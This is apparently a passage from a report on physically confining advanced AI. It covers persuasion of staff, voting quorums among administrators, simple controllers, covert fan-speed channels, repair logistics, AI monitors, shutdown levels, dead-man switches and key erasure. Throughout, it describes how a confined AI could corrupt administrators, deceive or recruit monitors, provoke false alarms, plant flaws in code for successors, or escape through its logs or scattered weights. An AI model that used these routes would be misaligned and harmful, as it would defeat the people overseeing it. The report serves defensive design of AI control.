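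The participants also had no reason to resist. Staff at a confinement facility would know that they were talking to an AI and could lose their jobs for breaking strict rules. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test people trained to resist, and such a test would be valuable. On the other hand, staff might talk to the confined AI for months instead of 14 minutes, and it would be more capable than the systems in the experiments, none of which was trying to escape. It is hard to say which differences matter more, but it would be reckless to assume that professional staff are immune.

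The AI systems normally answered at once with almost 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. That pace is under 30 bits per second, more than 1,500 times slower than the 50-kilobit line that would protect the weights from theft. A facility could impose this pace on live conversations and let reviewers read longer documents offline. This would reduce the AI's persuasiveness to that of a champion debater, which would still be dangerous.

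The effects also faded over time. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later, and its effect on giving was no longer detectable about four and a half months after the donation experiment. A long break from the AI or regularly moving questioners to other work might therefore help. Hackenburg and colleagues did not measure the effects within the first days, so there is no evidence yet that waiting overnight before making a decision is enough. They also do not know whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

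Reviewers should not rely on their sense of whether the AI is lying. The share of false statements in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. A reviewer who has to approve a factual claim needs time and sources to check it.

### Five votes to loosen, three to tighten

Guillotine, the design by Mickens and colleagues, treats its human administrators as only partly trustworthy. Seven of them share the control console. At least five must agree to move the AI to a looser isolation level, but three can move it to a stricter one. A tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys enforces the five-person requirement. The supervising software can tighten the isolation on its own but can never loosen it.

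If the AI corrupts each administrator independently with probability *p*, the probability that it corrupts at least five of the seven is:

21*p*⁵(1 − *p*)² + 7*p*⁶(1 − *p*) + *p*⁷

The terms are the probabilities that exactly five, six and seven administrators are corrupted, and 21 is the number of ways to choose five people out of seven. The same method gives the probability that at least three are corrupted.

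| Chance of corrupting each administrator | Five or more corrupted | Three or more corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 77% |

The quorum is very effective against a moderately persuasive AI. If the AI had a 0.2 probability of persuading each administrator, a facility with a single administrator would fail one time in five, while Guillotine's would fail about one time in 200. The benefit shrinks quickly as the AI becomes more persuasive, and it also shrinks over time. If the AI could try again each year at the same probability, with new arguments or new administrators, the risk of failure over 20 years would be about 9%.

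If five of the seven administrators are corrupted, they can loosen the confinement, and the two who remain honest are one vote short of the three needed to tighten it again. If only four are corrupted, they cannot loosen it, and the other three can still tighten it. Requiring six votes to loosen the confinement would stop five corrupted administrators from loosening it, but they could still block any tightening.

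A builder could instead let any single administrator tighten the isolation. The AI would then have to corrupt all seven to prevent it, and at a 0.2 chance for each, the probability of that is about 1 in 78,000. But this would cause more false alarms and let one resentful employee easily stop the work. Guillotine's strictest level destroys the whole installation, and the rule as written lets three administrators order it, so a rival state that wanted to wreck the project would need only three of them. It seems better to let one person order any step that the staff can reverse and to require more votes for destruction.

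These figures assume that the administrators are corrupted independently, but the same AI is persuading all seven. Suppose that one time in five it finds an argument that works on each administrator with probability 0.8, and that otherwise each gives in with probability 0.05. The average chance per administrator is still 0.2, but the chance of corrupting five or more is about 17%, some 36 times the figure for independent administrators. If the argument convinces either everyone or no one, the chance is 20%, the same as with a single administrator.

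Administrators can also share an influence that doesn't come from the AI, such as an employer, a deadline or a belief that the system is harmless. OpenAI's staff let their test continue after the alarm in June 2026, and nobody has suggested that an AI persuaded them to. Seven managers from the same company might all have made the same decision.

The remedy is to make the administrators as different from one another as possible and to show them a questioner's report instead of the AI's own words. They could come from different professions and employers, with some appointed by a regulator. To persuade several of them, an argument from the AI would have to come through in the report and appeal to people who have little in common. This reduces the dependence between administrators by an amount nobody can currently measure, so a safety case should not rely on the 0.5% figure.

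The quorum also creates a staffing problem that Mickens and colleagues do not discuss. An administrator asleep at home cannot vote to tighten, and remote voting would need a communications line into the building. Keeping three administrators on site at all times takes 504 hours of work a week, or 72 hours for each of the seven. Even then, if the AI won over just one of the three on duty, it could delay a vote until a colleague arrived. A real facility would need either about 15 administrators, with a larger quorum for loosening, or a rule that lets one person tighten.

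Turchin recommends that a group discuss any communication with the AI, since colleagues catch one another's mistakes. But discussion can also spread a persuasive argument from one administrator to the rest. The facility could keep most of the benefit and reduce the risk by having administrators vote alone and in writing on whether to loosen the confinement before they meet. After the discussion, they could withdraw their approval, but anyone who had voted against loosening it could not switch to approval until the next scheduled vote.

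## Running the building with simple, non-learning software

Plain hardware or non-learning software should run a confinement facility's doors, cooling, power, alarms and routine upkeep, because the AI cannot persuade either of them, as it might persuade the people there. Non-learning software does a fixed job and does not plan or generate text or code. A language model that reads the alarms, advises the technicians and adjusts the pumps, of the kind a manager might install in an ordinary building, would be a second capable system with control over the facility, and the confined AI could try to recruit or deceive it.

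### Why simple controls are harder to attack

Armstrong prefers "dumb" precautions, such as a wall instead of an electronic lock, because they accept no input signals. An electronic lock runs software that does, and an AI that can influence one of those signals might hack it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that engineers already understand the effects of physical precautions well, which is not true of most clever precautions.

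Simple controls are also easier to test. A controller for a two-door entrance might have five on/off inputs: a sensor and a button for each door, and a fire alarm. If the controller has no memory, an inspector can try all 32 combinations in an hour. A neural network that reads a 100-pixel greyscale image has more possible inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A simple controller is still vulnerable if someone can rewrite its program. Stuxnet changed the programs of the controllers that ran Iran's uranium centrifuges and showed the operators normal readings recorded earlier while the machines broke. In 2017 attackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a key switch that can block reprogramming, but someone had left the switch in the position that allows it. A confinement facility should use controllers that nobody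 can reprogram without replacing a chip.

### Interlocks and separate safety circuits

The two entrance doors don't need software. The current that releases each door's bolt can pass through a switch that closes only when the other door is shut, so the doors can't both be open at the same time, whatever any computer does. People must still be able to get out in a fire, so each door also needs a push bar that draws the bolt mechanically and sets off an alarm. The bar is of very little use to the AI, which can't push it, but it would help a thief, so the guards have to treat every use of it as a possible theft.

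Cooling is harder because the AI can heat its own chips by computing more, so a thermostat would let it control the fans. In 2016 Mordechai Guri and colleagues showed that malware could send up to 900 bits an hour to a nearby phone by varying a computer's fan speed. Fans that always run at full speed close this channel and need no controller. A fan's power use grows roughly with the cube of its speed, so full speed takes about three times as much power as 70% speed. A site with two servers can easily supply the extra power, but a gigawatt site would probably need a controller.

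Where a controller is necessary, nuclear plants show how to limit the damage it can do. Their operating controls adjust pumps and valves all day. A separate protection system, with its own sensors, cables and cabinets, serves mainly to stop the reactor. It often has four channels and acts when any two detect danger. In most pressurised-water reactors, electromagnets hold up the control rods, so the rods drop if the power fails.

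If each channel independently misses one danger in 100, the chance that at least three of the four miss it is about 4 in a million. A flaw shared by all four would cause a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. Engineers reduce this risk by adding a backup of a different kind. In 2003, while the reactor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio was shut down, a computer worm disabled a safety display for almost five hours, but the analogue backup kept working.

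An AI facility could copy this arrangement cheaply. An ordinary controller would run the coolant pumps, and a separate bimetal switch would cut power to the accelerators if the coolant got too hot. The switch contains a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, which a hacked pump controller could not prevent. The circuit that shuts the AI down on command must also be independent of the controller.

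### What a proof of correctness covers

Some jobs need software, such as checking a badge against a list of authorised staff. Mickens and colleagues want a mathematical proof that their hypervisor's code is correct, and they name seL4 as a precedent. seL4 is a kernel, the core of an operating system, which decides what memory and devices each program may use.

Gerwin Klein and colleagues published the first full proof for the seL4 kernel in 2009. It shows that roughly 8,700 lines of code do what a precise mathematical specification requires, and a proof-checking program verified each step. The proof rules out whole classes of error, including buffer overflows, in which excess data spills into neighbouring memory and may let an attacker take control. Later proofs covered the compiled machine code on some processors and showed that the kernel can stop one program from reading or changing another's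 data.

All of this assumes that the processor and any devices that write directly to memory work as their manuals describe. The original proof also assumed that the start-up code and several hundred lines of low-level code were correct. It doesn't cover timing, so one program may still signal to another by varying how long its operations take, a covert channel of the kind Lampson described.

The specification may also be wrong, and the kernel is only one part of the system. In a door controller, seL4 could stop a faulty badge reader from overwriting the program that works the lock. Showing that the program opens the right door would require a separate specification and proof.

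The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, or 11 excluding work on reusable tools. At the lower rate per line, proving a 500-line door program correct would take about eight person-months, and probably less, because kernels are unusually intricate. A builder could do this for a dozen small controllers. The software that drives modern GPUs runs to millions of lines, so nobody is likely to prove it correct soon, and it has to stay on the AI's side of the boundary.

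### How many repair visits remain

Simple software cannot replace a broken circuit board, so people must still go in. The number of visits depends on the size of the cluster. The largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, was trained on a cluster of 2,048 servers with eight GPUs each.

The best recent data come from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them. At that rate, the example cluster would have 33 interruptions a week, 26 of them from hardware.

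Many of these faults can be fixed without a visit. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 newer Nvidia chips in which ten GPU faults over 55 days produced an error code. The prescribed remedy for each was a restart, reset or reboot. *Leto* (2026) cites one study in which restarting the job on the same hardware was enough after 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and another, of 256 GPUs, in which it was enough after 73%. In *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which covers a year of running 128 second-hand GPUs, only 8 of 58 incidents (14%) required a new part.

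According to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), about 2% of IBM's servers crashed each month from hardware faults, and 5% in the worst case. Most of these crashes required manual repair, usually by the vendor.

| Assumption | Visits a week for 2,048 servers |
|---|---|
| 14% of interruptions at Meta's rate need a new part | 5 |
| IBM's average crash rate, one visit per crash | 9 |
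| IBM's worst crash rate, one visit per crash | 24 |
| Every hardware interruption at Meta's rate needs a visit | 26 |

Ten visits a week is a reasonable central estimate, but operators should plan for bad months. In one Meta research cluster, the rate varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day, according to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024). Salpekar and colleagues also report a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, nearly three times the rate per server in their smaller job.

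If each visit takes two technicians three hours, ten visits a week take 60 hours of work, less than two full-time jobs. The labour is cheap, but technicians would open a machine 520 times a year. Each time, vetted but fallible people handle the hardware that confines the AI, and a new part may enter the building.

The small site with two servers would need a visit about once every two years, while a rack of 72 GPUs would need two to six a year. In such a building, the machinery around the computers needs more work than the computers. For example, a frequently used shielded door reaches the end of its rated life long before the average server fails.

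### Spare machines, sealed modules and whole racks

The easiest way to reduce visits is to install more servers than the work requires and leave the broken ones in place. At ten failures a week, 130 servers, or about 6% of the cluster, would have failed after three months. Technicians could then repair them all in one session while the AI is switched off. At 26 failures a week, the same schedule would need about 17% spare capacity.

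Ordinary operators already keep reserves of this size. IBM holds about 10% of its servers as a buffer, and *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates that large systems need 5% to 20% extra capacity to absorb GPU failures. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the GPUs in 130 spare servers would cost about $32 million. That is a lot to spend to avoid about 500 visits a year, though it is small compared with the half a billion dollars for the cluster's GPUs.

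Non-learning software can manage the reserve. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a failed server first goes through automated tests and repairs and reaches a technician only if these don't work. Meanwhile, extra servers assigned to the job in advance take over. The Aurora supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory has a similar automated system, which makes some repairs and requests new parts under "multi-strike" rules (*Aurora*, 2025).

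Operators can also remove the least reliable servers before the AI arrives. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Some of these exclusions were precautionary, so not all of them indicate a defect. But running harmless computation for a few months would expose many of the unreliable servers while repairs are still safe.

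Sealed modules would keep technicians out. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft ran 864 servers in a steel cylinder filled with dry nitrogen on the seabed off Orkney. It reported that they failed at one-eighth the rate of servers on land, and suspected that the nitrogen and the absence of people were the reasons. Armstrong suggested filling the AI's cage with inert gas for security, and Microsoft's results suggest the gas could also make the hardware more reliable. However, Microsoft's servers were not packed with GPUs, and many of the failures in Meta's clusters come from GPU memory, which nitrogen may not help. Inspectors also could not search a sealed module for hardware that someone added before the module was closed.

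Replacing whole racks works badly at scale, although it spares anyone from having to open a machine. The example cluster would fill about 228 racks of 72 GPUs, each equivalent to nine servers. If the operators replaced a rack after its second server failure, ten failures a week would mean five new racks a week. They would replace the entire cluster in less than a year and would have to inspect every new rack on arrival. For a small site, replacing a whole server every two years is sensible, especially if the replacement has been in the storeroom since before the AI arrived.

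### Learning systems in ordinary data centres

Commercial operators are moving towards learned controls. In 2018 Google said that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres and saving about 30% of the cooling energy on average. If a gigawatt site used 100 megawatts for cooling, a 30% saving would be worth about $16 million a year at $60 per megawatt-hour. Giving up that saving would be a minor expense at a site whose chips cost well over $10 billion. A two-server site would give up a saving of only a kilowatt or two.

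Learned systems now direct repairs as well. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that Google has used for six months in more than 50 clusters. It uses a faulty machine's test results, sensor readings and error messages to identify the component most likely at fault and prescribe a repair for a technician to carry out. It reduced downtime on GPU machines by 18.3% compared with hand-written rules.

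Learning software that chooses repairs based on error messages would be a poor choice for a confinement facility. The messages come from the machines on which the AI runs, and an AI that could forge one might choose which part a technician removes next. It might fool fixed rules too, but inspectors can read those rules and see which message leads to which repair.

Wen and colleagues' figures also suggest that the older method, hand-written rules, is practical. Going back to it would increase downtime on GPU machines by about 22%, and Google still uses it when the neural network is unavailable. A language model that interprets the log messages cut the time an engineer needs to define about 400 symptoms for a new type of machine from two months to one. Without the model, a facility with a single type of machine would need the extra month only once.

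### Code that an AI wrote

A controller that contains no AI may still run code that an AI wrote. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and the share at the leading AI companies has risen much since then. Suppliers of locks, pumps and alarm panels use the same programming assistants, so the confined AI might be a later version of the model that helped write the door controller's code.

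An AI that wanted to help its successors could leave a subtle flaw in such code. The flaw would look like an ordinary mistake, but a later model that reasoned similarly might know where to look for it. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The more likely problem is an honest error that a tired programmer missed because the code appeared to work, but a hostile AI could exploit that just as well.

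Even basic components contain a lot of software. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) describes a network card that Meta designed for its own servers. About 3% of the cards in use began to fail when their servers started up, and engineers needed three weeks to find the cause. The fault had been in the card's built-in software from the beginning, but it appeared only after someone changed a setting across the company's servers. A facility that freezes its settings after testing would avoid this kind of failure, but it would also keep any flaws that testing missed, including ones that the supplier later corrects.

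One precaution is to buy controllers whose software was written before about 2020, when AI systems could not yet write much useful code. Old software has known security flaws, but these matter less on a controller with no network connection. The builder must also check the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, pointed out in 1984 that a doctored compiler could insert a backdoor into a program whose source code looks clean.

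A correctness proof is a better answer because it holds no matter who wrote the code. An AI could write the proof, provided that people wrote the specification and trust the much smaller program that checks each step. If the proof covers the machine code, as it does for seL4 on some processors, a doctored compiler can't undermine it either. People would have to read a few pages of specification carefully instead of thousands of lines of code.

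### Using one AI to watch another

One objection is that simple devices and human guards can't follow what a capable AI is doing, so only another AI can watch it. Turchin proposes a narrow AI, probably a fairly simple neural network, that learns the normal patterns of data inside the main system and raises an alarm when they change. The main AI must have no access to this monitor, which might be hard-coded into remote hardware. Turchin thinks an AI that decides to betray its operators could start trying to hide that decision as little as a millisecond later.

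The need for speed alone doesn't require an AI monitor, since an electronic switch can act within microseconds. A simple circuit can detect that the confined AI is using more power or memory than usual, which Turchin also lists as a trigger, but it can't recognise a dangerous plan in a page of reasoning. A learned monitor might, and since nobody would know its exact trigger levels, nobody could reveal them to the confined AI.

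The facility can have such a monitor without giving it any control over the building. A one-way link would send it a copy of the AI's activity, and its only output would be a single wire to the alarm circuit. A signal on that wire could tighten the isolation but never loosen it, a restriction that Mickens and colleagues also place on their supervising software. If the AI deceived or recruited the monitor, the monitor could fail to raise an alarm or raise false ones, but it could not open a door or switch off a pump.

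A silent monitor would still be dangerous, so the fixed limits on output and power have to work without it. False alarms are a subtler problem. A monitor that makes one judgement a second and is wrong once in a million times would raise a false alarm about every 12 days. An AI that learned to provoke more of them could wear down the staff until they asked for a less sensitive setting. Changing the monitor's sensitivity should therefore require as many votes as loosening the isolation.

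Turchin would also have a narrow AI watch the operators for drowsiness, changes in emotion and unauthorised access to data. Plain access records can reveal unauthorised access. Judging emotions is riskier, because a deceived monitor could cast suspicion on an administrator who was about to vote for a shutdown. The monitor's reports about staff should go to someone outside the shift, and nobody should lose a vote because of a report until that person has investigated it.

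## Shutting down, disconnecting and destroying the system

Most alarms in a confinement facility will be false, so operators need reversible responses as well as irreversible ones. Guillotine, the design by Mickens and colleagues, has six isolation levels.

| Level | What happens | What it takes to resume |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The AI exchanges data through monitored ports | – |
| 2. Probation | The supervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or records more of the AI's activity | A command |
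| 3. Severed | The AI loses every port, but its processors stay on | A command |
| 4. Offline | All processors lose power, and switches disconnect the outside cables | Reconnecting the cables and restarting |
| 5. Decapitation | Kill switches also damage the cables | New cables, fitted by hand |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding, an electromagnetic pulse or other means destroys the machines, cables and cooling | A new facility |

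### From severed ports to a destroyed building

At the severed level, a large model will probably stop almost all computation, because it also reaches its GPUs through ports. Its memory stays intact, and the supervisor's processors can read that memory or give the AI simulated inputs to see how it reacts. Cutting the power would erase the memory and the evidence in it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of Llama 3.1 take up 810 of them. Copying the other 470 gigabytes to a disk at three gigabytes a second takes less than three minutes.

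Waiting those three minutes is reasonable only if the supervisor is still working properly. If it isn't, Guillotine goes straight to the offline level, which also cuts power to the supervisor's processors. Disconnecting the cables adds protection because someone with remote access can often restart a server that is only switched off. A building with batteries or a generator still has power when disconnected from the grid, so the switch has to be between the accelerators and every source of power.

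Damaging the cables gives honest staff time to stop a colleague who wants to restart the AI, but a technician with spare parts might replace them within an hour. The operators could delay a restart for longer, without damaging anything, by moving one essential part of the power supply to another site.

Mickens and colleagues let the supervising software move the AI to a stricter level on its own, and they do not exclude destruction from the levels it can choose. A software error could therefore destroy the building. It would be safer to connect the software only to the switches for the offline level and below, and to put the destruction controls on a separate circuit that only people can operate.

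### Heartbeats and dead-man switches

A heartbeat is a short signal that two machines exchange at regular intervals to confirm that both are still working. In Guillotine, the supervisor's processors exchange heartbeats with the control console, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them. Cutting the wire between them therefore stops the AI rather than freeing it from the console's control.

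Mickens and colleagues don't specify an interval between heartbeats. If heartbeats came once a second and the system shut down after three were missed, an AI that had disabled the console could keep sending data for about three seconds. In that time it could send six pages of text over a 50-kilobit-per-second line, or 375 megabytes over a gigabit line. Shutting down after one missed heartbeat would be quicker, but if the equipment lost one in 100,000, false alarms would shut the AI down on most days. The heartbeats also need a code that changes each time, or an AI could record one and replay it.

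Two machines can keep exchanging heartbeat signals after everyone in the building is dead. Turchin suggests a switch that turns the system off unless a human confirms, perhaps every hour, that it may keep running. An hour is far too long to prevent a quick escape, but the switch is useful if the staff are dead, locked out or overpowered.

Railways have long used dead-man switches, and one failed near Waterfall, in New South Wales, in 2003. The train driver had a heart attack, but the weight of his legs apparently held the safety pedal in position. The train derailed at speed, killing him and six passengers. Staff who have to press a button every hour will also start to do it without thinking. Requiring them instead to enter the AI's current power use at the console would at least make them look at the meter.

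*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes dead-man switches for computers worldwide. Each device would receive a regular "All-OK" signal and would lock out AI software if the signal stopped. The design partly addresses the worry that a superintelligence might kill or bribe the people with the authority to switch it off. But anyone who could jam the signal could shut down AI services over a wide area.

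A missing signal should trigger only steps that people can reverse. Engineers can build the power switch with a spring that opens it unless an electric current holds it closed, so that a cut wire or a blackout disconnects the AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) applies the same principle to emergency circuit breakers for AI, which should disconnect it if someone compromises the breaker itself. The controls for destroying the system need the opposite design, so that a blackout does not trigger them.

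### What has to be destroyed

An AI needs power, processors, communication and memory, but Wittkotter and Yampolskiy point out that only its memory defines it. If a fire melted every processor but left one disk readable, somebody could run the AI again elsewhere. The operators therefore need an up-to-date list of everything that holds part of it:

- the weights, in the GPUs' memory and on the disks from which the servers load them
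- backups, spare servers in the storeroom and failed drives that await disposal
- the AI's notes, messages and programs, including copies on the reviewers' machines
- logs of its activity
- the encryption keys for all of these.

Investigators will want to keep the logs to find out what went wrong, but Turchin warns that a stopped AI may have planned to escape through people reading its logs. Similarly, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer writes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that an AI might design the work it leaves behind to trick people into reactivating it outside its sandbox. The operators could keep the supervisor's numerical records, such as power use and the time and size of each message. They could seal the AI's text and let only people with no power over its confinement read it.

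### Keys, disks and fire

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the current US guidance on erasing data, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). The guidance defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". A confinement facility should make access infeasible even for a powerful state.

Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the guidance's three methods. "Clear" means overwriting the storage that users can reach, which defeats casual attempts at recovery. "Purge" covers stronger techniques, such as erasing encryption keys, which should prevent recovery even in a laboratory. "Destroy" means shredding, burning or otherwise ruining the media.

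| Method | Time | Certainty | Danger to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing the keys | Less than a second | Very high if everything was encrypted and no other copy of the key exists | None |
| Overwriting a two-terabyte drive | 11 minutes at 3 gigabytes a second; over 2 hours on a typical hard disk | Moderate, because a drive may have areas that users can't reach | None |
| Shredding the drives | Minutes per drive, after someone has removed it | High if the pieces are small | Low with proper equipment |
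| Burning, flooding or blowing up the building | Seconds to hours | Uncertain for any particular drive | Severe |

Erasing keys is quick because a typical key is only 32 bytes long, however large the disk. Without the key, a thief would have to search through about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. The September 2025 revision kept this method and expanded the advice on it, including when an organisation may rely on keys managed outside the device. For most other techniques, NIST (2025) now refers readers to a standard from the engineering association IEEE, specifications from the National Security Agency (NSA) or a standard that their organisation has approved.

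Erasing the key protects only data that was encrypted from the start. The AI must also never be able to read the key, because it could send the key's 32 bytes over the slow line in five milliseconds, and an accomplice could then decrypt a stolen disk. A separate device should therefore encrypt and decrypt the disks.

The weights are usually unencrypted in memory while the model runs. In 2008 J. Alex Halderman and colleagues showed that ordinary memory chips can hold their contents for seconds or minutes after losing power, and for longer if someone cools them. The supervisor should overwrite the memory before cutting the power, if it still can. Otherwise the machine-room door has to keep intruders out for several minutes after the shutdown.

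Many drives have a built-in erase command, which is faster than overwriting but requires trusting the manufacturer to have implemented it correctly. When Michael Wei and colleagues tested such commands on solid-state drives in 2011, one drive reported success although all its data was still there. NIST says the 2025 revision of its media sanitization guidelines addresses how to establish this trust. According to Blancco, which sells erasure software, the revision distinguishes between confirming that an erase operation finished and confirming that the data is gone. In an emergency, operators would have time only to confirm that the operation finished, so they need to have tested beforehand, on identical drives, that the command removes the data.

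Data can survive fires and explosions. Engineers recovered about 99% of the data from a hard disk that fell to earth when the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, although they could not read two others from the wreck. Flooding a building ruins its electronics but may leave the disks legible, and an electromagnetic pulse may destroy a drive's circuits without erasing its memory cells. Shredding is harder than it used to be because storage is denser. A two-terabyte memory card covers about 165 square millimetres, so a fragment two millimetres square would contain the cells for almost 50 gigabytes. It is doubtful whether any laboratory could read them, and if the encryption key had been erased, the data would be useless anyway.

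Operators can also make key erasure reversible. They could keep a second copy of the key at another site, split among several custodians by a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, so that no small group can reconstruct it. Staff could then erase the key in the building at the first sign of a break-in, and the custodians could restore it if the alarm was false. To destroy the data permanently, the custodians would destroy their parts of the key, which they could do safely and after careful discussion.

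### How easily each step should trigger

The harder a step is to reverse, the more evidence should be needed to trigger it. Suppose a facility has three independent detectors, each with a 0.1% chance of giving a false alarm on an ordinary day and a 5% chance of missing a real emergency. If the operators connected the detectors directly to the means of destruction, the chances of needless destruction and of a missed emergency would depend on how many detectors had to agree.

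| Detectors that must agree | False destruction | Real emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | About once a year | 0.01% |
| Two of three | About once in 900 years | 0.7% |
| All three | About once in 2.7 million years | 14% |

With the two-of-three rule, the system makes a mistake when at least two detectors are wrong. If each is wrong with probability *p*, the chance of that is:

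3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

Setting *p* to 0.001 gives a daily chance of false destruction of about 3 in a million, and setting it to 0.05 gives the chance of missing an emergency.

If real emergencies are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a real emergency occurs once every hundred years on average. Fewer than 1% of the destructions would then be justified under the any-one rule, compared with about 90% under the two-of-three rule.

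Common-cause failures, such as a power surge that sets off all three detectors at once, make both false destructions and misses more frequent. Nuclear engineers often allow for them by assuming that a fixed share of each component's failures affects all the components together. If that share is 10%, the two-of-three rule produces a false destruction about once in 27 years instead of once in 900, and the miss rate rises to about 1.1%. An AI that understood the detectors could probably raise the miss rate much further.

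For disconnection, it is clearly best to let any one detector trigger the action. This would cause one needless stop a year, losing perhaps a day's work, and the detectors would miss only about one emergency in 8,000. Using the same rule for destruction would needlessly destroy a building every year and might kill the people in it.

Destruction is also rarely urgent. Once the AI is offline it can't do anything, so the operators can take days to decide whether to destroy it. The main exception is an armed attack on the site, and erasing the local key deals with that in less than a second. So there is little reason to let any detector start a fire or an explosion, whatever the voting rule.

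Gruetzemacher makes a similar distinction for emergencies on a national or global scale. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers that people can quickly reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. Against a hostile AI, he recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. When an alarm sounds in a confinement facility, the staff don't yet know whether the cause is an accident or a hostile AI. They can begin with an automatic disconnection and then treat the AI as hostile until they know more.

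### Emergency destruction in practice

On 23 January 1968, North Korean forces captured the USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, in international waters. One sailor died while destroying secret material. The ship had carried more than 500 classified documents and pieces of equipment. *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo* (Mobley, 2015) reports that the NSA concluded that perhaps 80% of the documents and 95% of the cryptologic equipment survived the crew's efforts to destroy them.

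The US Department of Defense's *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo* describes a sensible plan, in which the ship's crew was to destroy the keys first, then the machines, then the codes and finally the manuals. But the ship's equipment for destroying them was inadequate, according to the National Security Archive, and the Navy blamed personnel on board for failing to plan and train for an emergency.

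The crew also had too much to destroy. According to the NSA's damage assessment (NSA, 1969), officials had presumed that the ship had unloaded its old keys as directed. They learned only when they debriefed the crew, about a year after the capture, that the keys for November and December 1967 had still been on board. The NSA also found that the ship had carried four key generators it had no use for. An AI facility could easily accumulate old disks and test copies in the same way, which is a reason to destroy them weekly rather than leave them for an emergency.

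The NSA expected enemies to capture equipment occasionally and relied on daily key changes to protect its messages, according to a history released by the Department of Defense. It thought the Soviet Union could not use the Pueblo's machines without the keys, but did not know that a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, was already selling the keys to the Soviets. Erasing a key in the AI's building would fail in the same way if one of the custodians had sold the copies.

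The North Koreans also held the crew and interrogated some of the technicians as many as 20 times, which the NSA thought saved them three to six months of technical analysis. Destroying an AI likewise doesn't destroy what its designers know.

The Pueblo could in theory have carried equipment that automatically blew up its secret material. The Department of Defense paper says that such equipment was generally considered too dangerous to have on a ship. A confinement facility with dozens of staff has the same problem, even if it is far enough from its neighbours that an explosion would not harm them.

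On 1 April 2001, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. Like the crew of the Pueblo 33 years earlier, the 24 people aboard improvised ways to destroy secret material. They poured hot coffee into computers and attacked equipment with an axe. A review by the Navy and the NSA, which The Intercept published in 2017, found that the crew had not properly prepared for emergency destruction and that secret material had survived. Staff at an AI facility would have more time than an aircrew, but they would need regular drills and a destruction system that one frightened person can operate.

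Rocket engineers take automatic and remote-controlled destruction more seriously. A flight-termination system stops or breaks up a rocket that strays towards a populated area. Mickens and colleagues compare Guillotine's physical safeguards to those of rockets but don't set a reliability target. US launch rules, however, require a flight-termination system to have a design reliability of 99.9% at 95% confidence where an accident could have severe consequences. Demonstrating this by testing complete systems would take about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure, so engineers rely instead on duplicate parts, component tests and analysis.

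The first full Starship that SpaceX launched, in April 2023, took about 40 seconds to break up after its termination system fired. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, although the rocket was flying normally, because badly configured ground equipment had lost its data. Officials have to destroy a rocket they can't track because it may be heading for a town, but operators who lose sight of a confined AI can disconnect it and then find out what happened.

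### Copies, hesitation and sabotage

Destroying a confined AI may not eliminate it, because copies may exist elsewhere. A small facility receives its model from a training site, which may still have the weights. Turchin writes that cloud computing makes AI systems harder to switch off, because outsiders often don't know where the machines are. Gruetzemacher describes an escaped AI that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news and restart the AI when the authorities relax their emergency measures.

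If a copy has escaped, destroying the confined copy may be a mistake. Researchers could use it to learn how the escaped one thinks and which tricks work on it, and an escaped AI might want the facility destroyed to prevent this. The operators should take the confined copy offline and keep it until they have accounted for the others. Destruction makes most sense before an escape, when the operators know of every copy and fear that someone will steal or restart the last one.

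The operators may also hesitate to shut the AI down. Conitzer notes that people may be tempted to keep an AI's benefits, and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm in June 2026. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would require every service that an AI develops to work without it, so that shutting it down wouldn't cause a collapse. Gruetzemacher thinks officials will authorise drastic measures more readily if they know that society can cope with them. Inside a facility, scheduled weekly shutdowns would help staff get used to stopping the AI and users learn to live with the interruption. They would also let a technician find out if the switch had jammed.

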